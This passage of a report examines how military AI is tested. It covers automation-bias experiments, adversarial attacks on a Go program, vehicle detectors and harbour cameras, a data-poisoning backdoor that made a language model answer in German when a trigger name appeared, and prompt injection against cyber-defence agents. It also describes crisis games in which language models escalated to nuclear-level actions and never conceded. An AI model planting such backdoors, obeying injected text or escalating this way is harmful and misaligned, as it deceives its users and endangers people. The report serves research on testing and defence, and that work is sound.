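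Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the advice deserved. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Heeding claims about testing is usually sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the other. The result therefore shows that cadets respond to credentials, but leaves open whether they can spot a bad recommendation from a system with good credentials.

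### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

The public group is a subset of a much larger sample. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the nine countries, which included the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

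Horowitz and Kahn explain this curve by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and experienced people know when to check it. The data fit this explanation but do not fully establish it, because the curve shows how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right. Switching less often is not an improvement if it means ignoring good advice. The top end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 respondents got full marks on the two quiz questions about AI.

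The curve does not appear to explain the cadets' results, although they scored much higher than the public on AI background. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background, practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower than the public's. None of those factors, including AI background, predicted the error by itself.

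The researchers did not measure the remaining explanations. West Point trains its cadets in military decisions and in using AI, but it also selects them. The cadets may also have tried harder because the task was close to their future job, whereas the members of the survey panel scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would help to separate the effects of training from those of selection.

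### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Cadets are not yet officers, and there is little direct evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The cadets' answers were similar. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, yet slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

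Moral advice seems to meet more resistance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who got advice from a robot often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None mentioned following the advice blindly.

However, people may not notice how much advice sways them, so such statements are weak evidence about behaviour. In the West Point experiment, attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings do not measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. An officer could sincerely say they are sceptical of AI and still approve most of what it recommends.

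### When nobody can check the advice

Participants deferred to the AI's advice much more often in two simulated drone-strike experiments. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to recall how it had been marked, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random.

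When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Making the robot more like a person had little effect. Even when a machine displayed its verdict in a text box, 65 per cent of people changed their minds.

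These rates are far higher than even the public's rate of roughly 35 per cent in the aircraft task. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most likely reason is that the aircraft guide let people check the advice. In the drone task, looking longer at the unmarked picture could not help, and participants never learned whether they had been right. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, it was reasonable to defer to it, and their mistake was assuming that a machine that appeared confident was competent.

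Participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that the people in the picture were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies. This suggests they took the simulated killing seriously, though most of them still deferred to the AI. Holbrook and colleagues called for tests with military personnel and realistic procedures. The West Point experiment has since tested military participants, but its task is no closer to a real strike.

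### Time pressure

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on advice, as it should if checking takes time. One reason may be differences in when people saw the advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation before they decided, and others only after giving their own answer.

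In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure overrelied on the AI more when its recommendation came first than in the other arrangements. People without time pressure showed no such difference. Another experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed work, gave mixed results. Once participants had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same without a time limit. If that happens outside the laboratory, giving a hurried team a few extra minutes may not immediately restore careful checking.

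Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people overrelied less on AI if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The standard experiment always requires this, so it may understate overreliance on a system like Maven, where the yellow box can already be on the image when the analyst first looks at it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the same people estimated again with advice from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half the images. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

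The experts moved 48 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate without the countdown and 54 per cent with it, a small but statistically significant rise (p = 0.017). In each condition, wrong advice overturned their right answers in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test that difference for significance, so it is at most a trend.

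The AI reduced the experts' average error, both with and without the countdown. But it did less well when the researchers judged answers by whether they fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. Of the 67 answers that crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, 38 went from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. The AI may not have caused every change, because some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of testing military software by average error alone, because a strike decision also depends on which side of a threshold an estimate falls.

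More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less, although that link was borderline. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a user's confidence is hard to interpret without knowing whether it came before or after the advice.

### Higher stakes

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. In the experiment, 52 people recruited online diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

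Twenty-four participants had to diagnose a mild disease and could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. The other 28 had to diagnose a life-threatening disease and could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The group with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also overrelied more on the AI, a statistically significant difference of small to medium size (r = 0.27).

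The stricter measure, how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice, fell from a median of 42 per cent to 33 per cent, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). A further analysis suggests why the extra effort did not help. People who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when stakes were low, but this link almost disappeared when stakes were raised, perhaps because anxious people used the time to persuade themselves to agree with the machine.

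The study is small, and its participants may not have felt the difference in stakes very strongly, since the typical person in both groups gave the diagnoses the highest possible rating for importance. It still counts against the assumption that officers will catch a machine's errors because lives depend on it.

### Explanations

Language models can generate fluent explanations for their recommendations, and analysts using Maven now work with such models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help. The lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o before answering. The prediction came alone or with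 a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, depending on the group.

Explanations did not make people more accurate. People agreed with the AI more often when its prediction came with an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral explanation. There was a similar trend for the mildly persuasive explanation, while the extremely persuasive one seems to have put some people off. People who read the extremely persuasive explanation also took much longer to answer.

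The extra agreement came largely from cases in which the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only a prediction followed right advice noticeably more often than wrong advice, and explanations narrowed that gap. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so the finding needs repeating. It makes sense, though, because people given no reasons have to look at the evidence themselves, and a plausible explanation gives them something else to judge.

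GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect the newer models to produce very different results, but they have not tested them on people. Better models make fewer errors, which should raise the team's score, but they may also write more convincing defences of the errors that remain.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

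Most of these participants were beginners at the task. Researchers recruited novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, usually for a single short session. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short a time to become bored with a system or lose the skill of working without it.

The advice was also wrong unusually often, about half the time for the cadets and 30 per cent of the time in Johnson's study. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Users of a very accurate detector might therefore accept a larger share of its few errors than the aircraft task suggests.

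The aircraft experiment also could not measure what happens when a system raises no alert. It always showed participants an aircraft, so they never had to notice one that the AI had missed.

Real consequences could make people rely on AI advice less or more. An officer who may face an investigation might check the advice more carefully, or might prefer to have followed it if something goes wrong. An experiment with a £4.50 bonus can't show which effect is stronger.

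The experimenters also chose when the advice would be wrong, but did not try to make the wrong advice convincing. An enemy would concentrate on cases in which a false target looks right to both the software and the person checking it. The aircraft task included something similar in its five harder rounds, where one identifying feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias, so the cadets' low error rate comes only from aircraft that they had a fair chance of identifying themselves.

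## Tests in which an opponent tries to mislead the AI

In an attack test, a group that security specialists call a red team tries to make the AI fail. Nobody did this in the laboratory experiments on advice, although some of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

An accuracy test measures a system's average performance on a fixed set of pictures or questions. In an attack test, an attacker sees how the system responds, changes the input and tries again, and the result is the success rate of the best attack they find. A detector that averages 99 per cent on an accuracy test can therefore score zero against an opponent who finds a kind of scene it always gets wrong and can produce that scene at will.

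A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because another attacker with more time or computing power might still succeed.

### A superhuman Go program with a reliable way to lose

The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

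The attacking program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions. It could show KataGo's neural network any position and see the output, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This trick won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attack lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

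Researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo, and the attacker found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacker won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

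The attacking program loses at Go to human amateurs, and its method is simple enough for a person to copy. A Go expert on the research team studied the game records and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

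KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of that defence and two other defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new tricks and KataGo learned to beat them. The other replaced the type of neural network. The table shows how often the attacker won against each defence, including the ban on early passing.

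| Defence | Earlier attack | New or retrained attack | Positions KataGo-style defender searched per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

Every defence worked well against the earlier attack, but a new attack then beat it in a large share of games. In February 2024 the developer added the latest tricks to KataGo's practice positions. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, again using a ring of stones.

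The defences did make attacks require more resources, and they worked better when the program had more time to think. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Extra time helped a program without such training much less. The original attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour. A defence that works in a test with ample thinking time could therefore fail in fast-paced work, where the software has to answer at once.

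How far this applies to military software is debatable. A robust Go program should have been easy to build, since the attacker can make only legal moves and the program's ordinary play is so strong. On the other hand, KataGo learned only from games against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this narrow experience caused the weakness. Current language models learn from far more varied material. They may also have blind spots, but the Go results can't show how many.

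The researchers also found that defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computing power. In the nine-round training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to beat them. An army may therefore keep up with new tricks if it quickly notices that it has been fooled and retrains its software.

### Camouflage

Camouflage hides the features that a detector relies on, while a decoy displays them where there is no real target. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary military camouflage affects a detector. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle and scored it by mean average precision, a scale up to 100 on which scores are higher when the detector names vehicles correctly and draws boxes around them accurately.

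The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as one tank from another. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a drone would detect a vehicle under a net from high above.

The team then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, recovering a little under half of what the detector had lost, without harming its performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. The gains came on foliage and netting. On multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing model imitated badly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although results varied enough between training runs that the fall may be due to chance.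 Retraining seems to help most when the defender already has a good idea of what the enemy's camouflage looks like.

Nobody had designed those nets and branches to defeat this particular detector, but researchers can compute patterns for that purpose. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), such patterns hid every vehicle in a physical test. The test used a small number of pictures of 3D-printed model cars against projected backgrounds, so the result is only weak evidence about real cars on real roads.

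### False signals

Jamming drowns out a signal and leaves a gap in the data, while a false signal produces a plausible but wrong reading, which is harder to notice. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of harbour defence, shows how much this difference matters, using drone boats of the kind that have attacked ships in the Black Sea and the Red Sea.

Harbour cameras can use AI to sort approaching boats into types. Reifschneider first tried printed patterns on the hull. The patterns hid the boat in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the camera's model or a close relative of it, and in 5 to 8 per cent when the attacker had developed them on a different kind of model. None of the 420 attempts made the camera label an attack boat as harmless. A boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, so a simple check for radar tracks with no matching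 camera detection would raise the alarm.

A physical disguise can mislead the AI even if the opponent knows nothing about the model. Some Houthi attack boats have been converted fishing boats with dummies aboard. The camera then shows a fishing boat and the radar shows a boat in the same place, so the two sensors agree.

Reifschneider therefore tested a further check, which flags boats approaching the harbour unusually fast for their apparent type. In simulated attacks, it caught 94 to 95 per cent of boats disguised as pleasure craft that headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. A check on speed alone caught about 12 per cent. An attacker who knew about the new check could approach at an angle and turn towards the target for the last nautical mile. The check still flagged most of these boats, but typically gave only half a minute's warning. Together, the two checks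 flagged 12.3 per cent of innocent pleasure craft, which would be a heavy burden in a busy port.

The study ran entirely on a computer and used recorded transponder tracks in place of radar data. It assumed that the attacker could not falsify the radar reading. Jamming or spoofing the radar would undermine that assumption, so these figures can't be used to predict how the checks would perform under electronic attack.

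### Corrupted training data

An opponent can also tamper with the examples that a system learns from. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the system's behaviour whenever a certain trigger appears. Two obvious protections are to test suspicious data before using it and to dilute it with plenty of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which both fail.

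In their simplest experiment, a small image classifier learned to read handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled each one a 7. They then tested the classifier on patched pictures of other digits, and it called 9.8 per cent of them 7s. Next they added 9,000 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with correct labels and no patch. The classifier then called 60.5 per cent of the patched test pictures 7s, but it almost never made this error on pictures without the patch.

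Clarke and colleagues propose that the classifier cannot tell from the corrupted pictures whether the patch or the low digits go with the label 7, because the two always appear together. The clean pictures show the same digits without the patch and with other labels, so the label 7 must depend on the patch.

A language model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, behaved the same way. Researchers trained it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it answered in German for 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that mentioned other names.

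An army that buys data from several suppliers and tests each batch separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with the others. The attack needed a minimum number of corrupted examples and worked best when the clean data closely resembled them. In the German experiment, about one example in 21 was corrupted, a proportion that would be hard to hide from a careful supplier.

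### Planted text

A language model receives its instructions as text, and the material it analyses is often text too. If an intercepted message contains an instruction to the model, such as to leave a certain unit out of the summary, the model may follow it as though its user had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It matters for platforms like Maven, where analysts question language models about intelligence, some of which an enemy may have written.

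Network defenders are arguably more exposed, because an intruder creates some of the log entries that their software reads. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build AI agents that read data from the service's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an article on the news site DefenseScoop, quotes an Army official as saying, "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An intruder could trick an agent that can disable accounts into locking out legitimate users, whereas an agent that can only write a summary will at worst mislead its reader. A useful test would therefore count the harmful actions that planted text causes, as well as the misleading answers.

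### Official testing

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called SABER to attack military AI under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme exists because researchers have shown many attacks in controlled settings but not in operational ones, which leaves the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

DARPA's SABER programme is to last two years. Its red team will spend nine months on exercises against self-driving ground vehicles and then repeat them against drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, argues that testers have concentrated too much on the AI model, since an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that builds the model. Attackers will receive different amounts of information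 about the target system, to measure how much it helps them, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

The work is still at an early stage, and DARPA's public documents so far describe plans but do not report success rates. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems in February. The software company Kitware has a $4 million contract and is developing physical attacks for the programme.

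SABER's targets are also autonomous vehicles. In a decision-support system, by contrast, a false target does harm only if a person approves it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI testing in general neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. To find out whether a headquarters is safe from deception, a red team would have to attack the software while officers are using it and count the false targets that the officers approve.

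### Whether people fall for the same tricks

People are easy to fool, so having an analyst check an AI system's output helps against deception only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a detector and an analyst would each accept 30 of 100 false targets when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, about nine false targets will get past both, but if they fall for the same 30, all 30 will get through and the analyst will have added no protection.

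In the Go experiments, the attack that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs. Later versions of the ring trick looked only subtly different to people and were no harder for them to counter, yet each one fooled the program again. Computed camouflage patterns may also fool software without fooling people. *VFACamou* (2026) describes many of them as easy for people to notice, and *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that software trained to look for the patterns can often spot them too. But *VFACamou* presents a method for making patterns that blend into their surroundings, so future patterns may be harder to spot.

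Ordinary concealment probably causes more errors that a detector and an analyst share. In *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023), a computed score for how well an object blends into its background agreed closely with human rankings. This suggests the same pictures tend to be hard for both, though it does not show that a detector and an analyst would miss the same ones. Training can help people find camouflaged objects. In *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* (Branch, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), volunteers who had been trained could locate a camouflaged object better than chance after seeing a picture for a twentieth of a second.

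Disguise is the hardest case because it can fool anyone who judges by appearance. A lookout who sees a fishing boat with figures on deck has the same false evidence as the camera. Reifschneider also cites a simulated surveillance task in which two-thirds of operators missed an important event in front of them, and experienced staff did no better than novices. Radar complemented the camera better than a human lookout did, because it measured something the disguise did not change.

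A person who would have seen through a trick unaided may miss it after seeing the software's answer. A beginner watching KataGo's ring fill up would also have seen the program estimate its chance of winning at 99 per cent. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, most people abandoned their own judgement when the machine's answer differed from it. The arithmetic above assumed that the analyst worked alone, but a real analyst usually sees the software's yellow box first.

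### What the attacker knows

Success rates in these tests depend heavily on how much access the testers have to the AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warns that laboratory attackers often have complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. Attacks tend to work less well with less access, as was the case with the hull patterns. The ring attack, which had been trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

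People were better at transferring the trick. The Go expert also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used rings against several more top programs. An enemy might therefore develop an attack on a freely available model and adapt it by hand to a secret one. No test of the software can measure how often real opponents could do this, or could get a copy of the system through theft or from captured equipment.

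The tests cannot predict when an attack will come either. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. A military system could also work well for years because no enemy has found the right trick, and until one did, its record would look the same as if it had no such weakness.

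## Simulated operations: planning exercises and crisis games

Armed forces use simulations to try out planning software. In planning exercises, officers use AI tools to plan operations in an invented battle. In crisis games, language models play or advise the leaders of hostile states.

A simulation can show that a system or a team is capable of a certain behaviour, good or bad. If the organisers change one condition and keep the rest the same, it can also show how that condition affects the behaviour. It can't show how often the behaviour would occur in a war, because the organisers chose the situations, the criteria for success and how hard the enemy would try.

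### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Teams of programmers, most of them from private companies, built AI tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then tried the tools in simulated combat.

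In DASH-1, held in April, American and Canadian battle managers decided which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that their average decision time fell to a seventh with the software. The software generated three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors about as often. Everyone did the unaided scenario first, so practice may explain part of the gain, though probably not most of it.

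The task in DASH-2, held in July, was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. But the general added that some of the AI's plans were not viable because of subtle errors, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather.

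The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true if people's plans often fail too, as the next experiment suggests.

DASH-3, in September, required fuller battle plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. British officers joined the Americans and Canadians. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that the best of them reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

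### What the DASH figures compare

The 97 per cent is the score for the best tools, while the 48 per cent appears to describe people in general. Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate the winner's true rate slightly. Suppose that seven tools each had a true rate of 85 per cent, and the judges scored 30 plans from each. Chance alone would raise the highest of the seven scores to about 93 per cent on average. But chance can't explain the whole gap, because if all seven tools were no better than the people, the highest score would typically be about 60 per cent.

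How the judges decided what was valid matters more. Henley does not report who they were or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they mainly checked fuel, range and timing, the tools had an advantage because software is good at arithmetic. Getting those calculations right is useful in a real headquarters, where a plan fails if the tanker aircraft arrives late. But a plan can pass every such check and still send the bombers along the route the enemy expects.

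The programmers had also built their tools for this kind of scenario. In DASH-2 they watched battle managers at work before designing anything and improved the software through repeated tests. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but the final score is weak evidence of how the software would perform in an unfamiliar kind of battle.

The simulation also could not fully reproduce weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A planner can work around a definite announcement more easily than around an uncertain forecast or a sensor that gradually loses its target. The general's example of what the AI got wrong in DASH-2 was weather, so DASH-3 may have been an easier test in an area where the tools had been weak.

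None of the published accounts of the 2025 experiments describes an enemy who learned how the tools worked and tried to mislead them. The DASH-3 percentages also compare software with people, although a commander would normally receive plans that people had reviewed and changed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Even a valid plan can need more work, and the comparison should include the time that takes.

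### How long it takes to check ten plans

The 400-fold figure for DASH-2 covers only the time needed to produce a plan. It leaves out review time. The staff took 320 seconds per plan and the AI took 0.8 seconds. If a person needs *c* seconds to check each AI plan, and the staff's own plans need no further check, then

speed gain = 320 ÷ (0.8 + *c*)

Staff make mistakes too, so a fairer comparison also adds *c* to their 320 seconds. The published accounts do not give checking times, so the ones below are invented.

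| Time to check one plan | Ten AI plans produced and checked | Speed gain per plan, checking only the AI's | Speed gain per plan, checking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 seconds | 400 times | 400 times |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 times | 11 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 5 times | 6 times |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

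If one person spends about 95 seconds checking each of the ten plans, the checking takes as long as the staff took to write their three. Finding a subtle error could easily take longer than 95 seconds, since the checker has to notice something the plan leaves out.

A headquarters could save time by stopping at the first valid plan. In one case in DASH-2, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid. If the tool's errors were independent, a checker who reliably recognised them would need to look at an average of 1.4 plans to find a valid one. At five minutes per plan, that would take about seven minutes, less than half the staff's 16 minutes. But the headquarters would then ignore most of the extra options, which the Air Force presents as a main benefit of the software. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person checking 6,000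 solutions at five minutes each would need 500 hours.

According to the Department of War, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in that case from 70 to more than 90 per cent, so at least two-thirds of the invalid ones had a common cause. A programmer who finds that cause can fix all of those errors at once, but an officer comparing ten options may not notice the flaw, because all ten may contain it.

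### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force connected several tools in an experiment called MASH. One tool identified and categorised objects, another matched them with suitable weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies built the three tools used in each simulation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, they completed five or six in the same time.

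This is one officer's estimate, and his team had a week of practice in between. Still, it is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH-1, which also came from people and software working together. Both are much nearer to the table's figures for checked plans than to 400.

Connecting the tools creates another risk, because an error in one tool's output is passed to the next. If three tools were each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, and nobody corrected errors between them, all three would be right for only 73 per cent of the final plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's report that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

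Another DASH experiment, which the Air Force described in September 2026, came closer to the conditions of a real operation. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, and Ohlund said the work "focused on game theory", the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. Participants faced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are harder to score because experts may disagree about whether a plan is good. Henley gives no performance figures in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

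### Language models in crisis games

Researchers who study crises worry about escalation, in which each side answers the other with a stronger threat or more violence. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models control nations in a simulated conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). The most escalatory model was the only one without training on human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

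In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to simulated teams of language models. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

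Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. A side won the game if it gained a large enough lead in territory.

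In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. That figure may overstate how often a model launched one, because Payne counts every action from 450 upwards on a scale that runs to 1,000, including threats against cities at 850 and final warnings at 950.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear-level action and Payne's program replaced it with all-out war, because the program sometimes made such actions more extreme to simulate accidents. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from a headline about this result and questions the design behind it. The two-to-one ratio depends on the accident rate Payne programmed, so it is not evidence about how nuclear wars start.

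The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their mildest action, returning all forces to their original positions, made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

### Deadlines and wording

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The results differed sharply between the two groups. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

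| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

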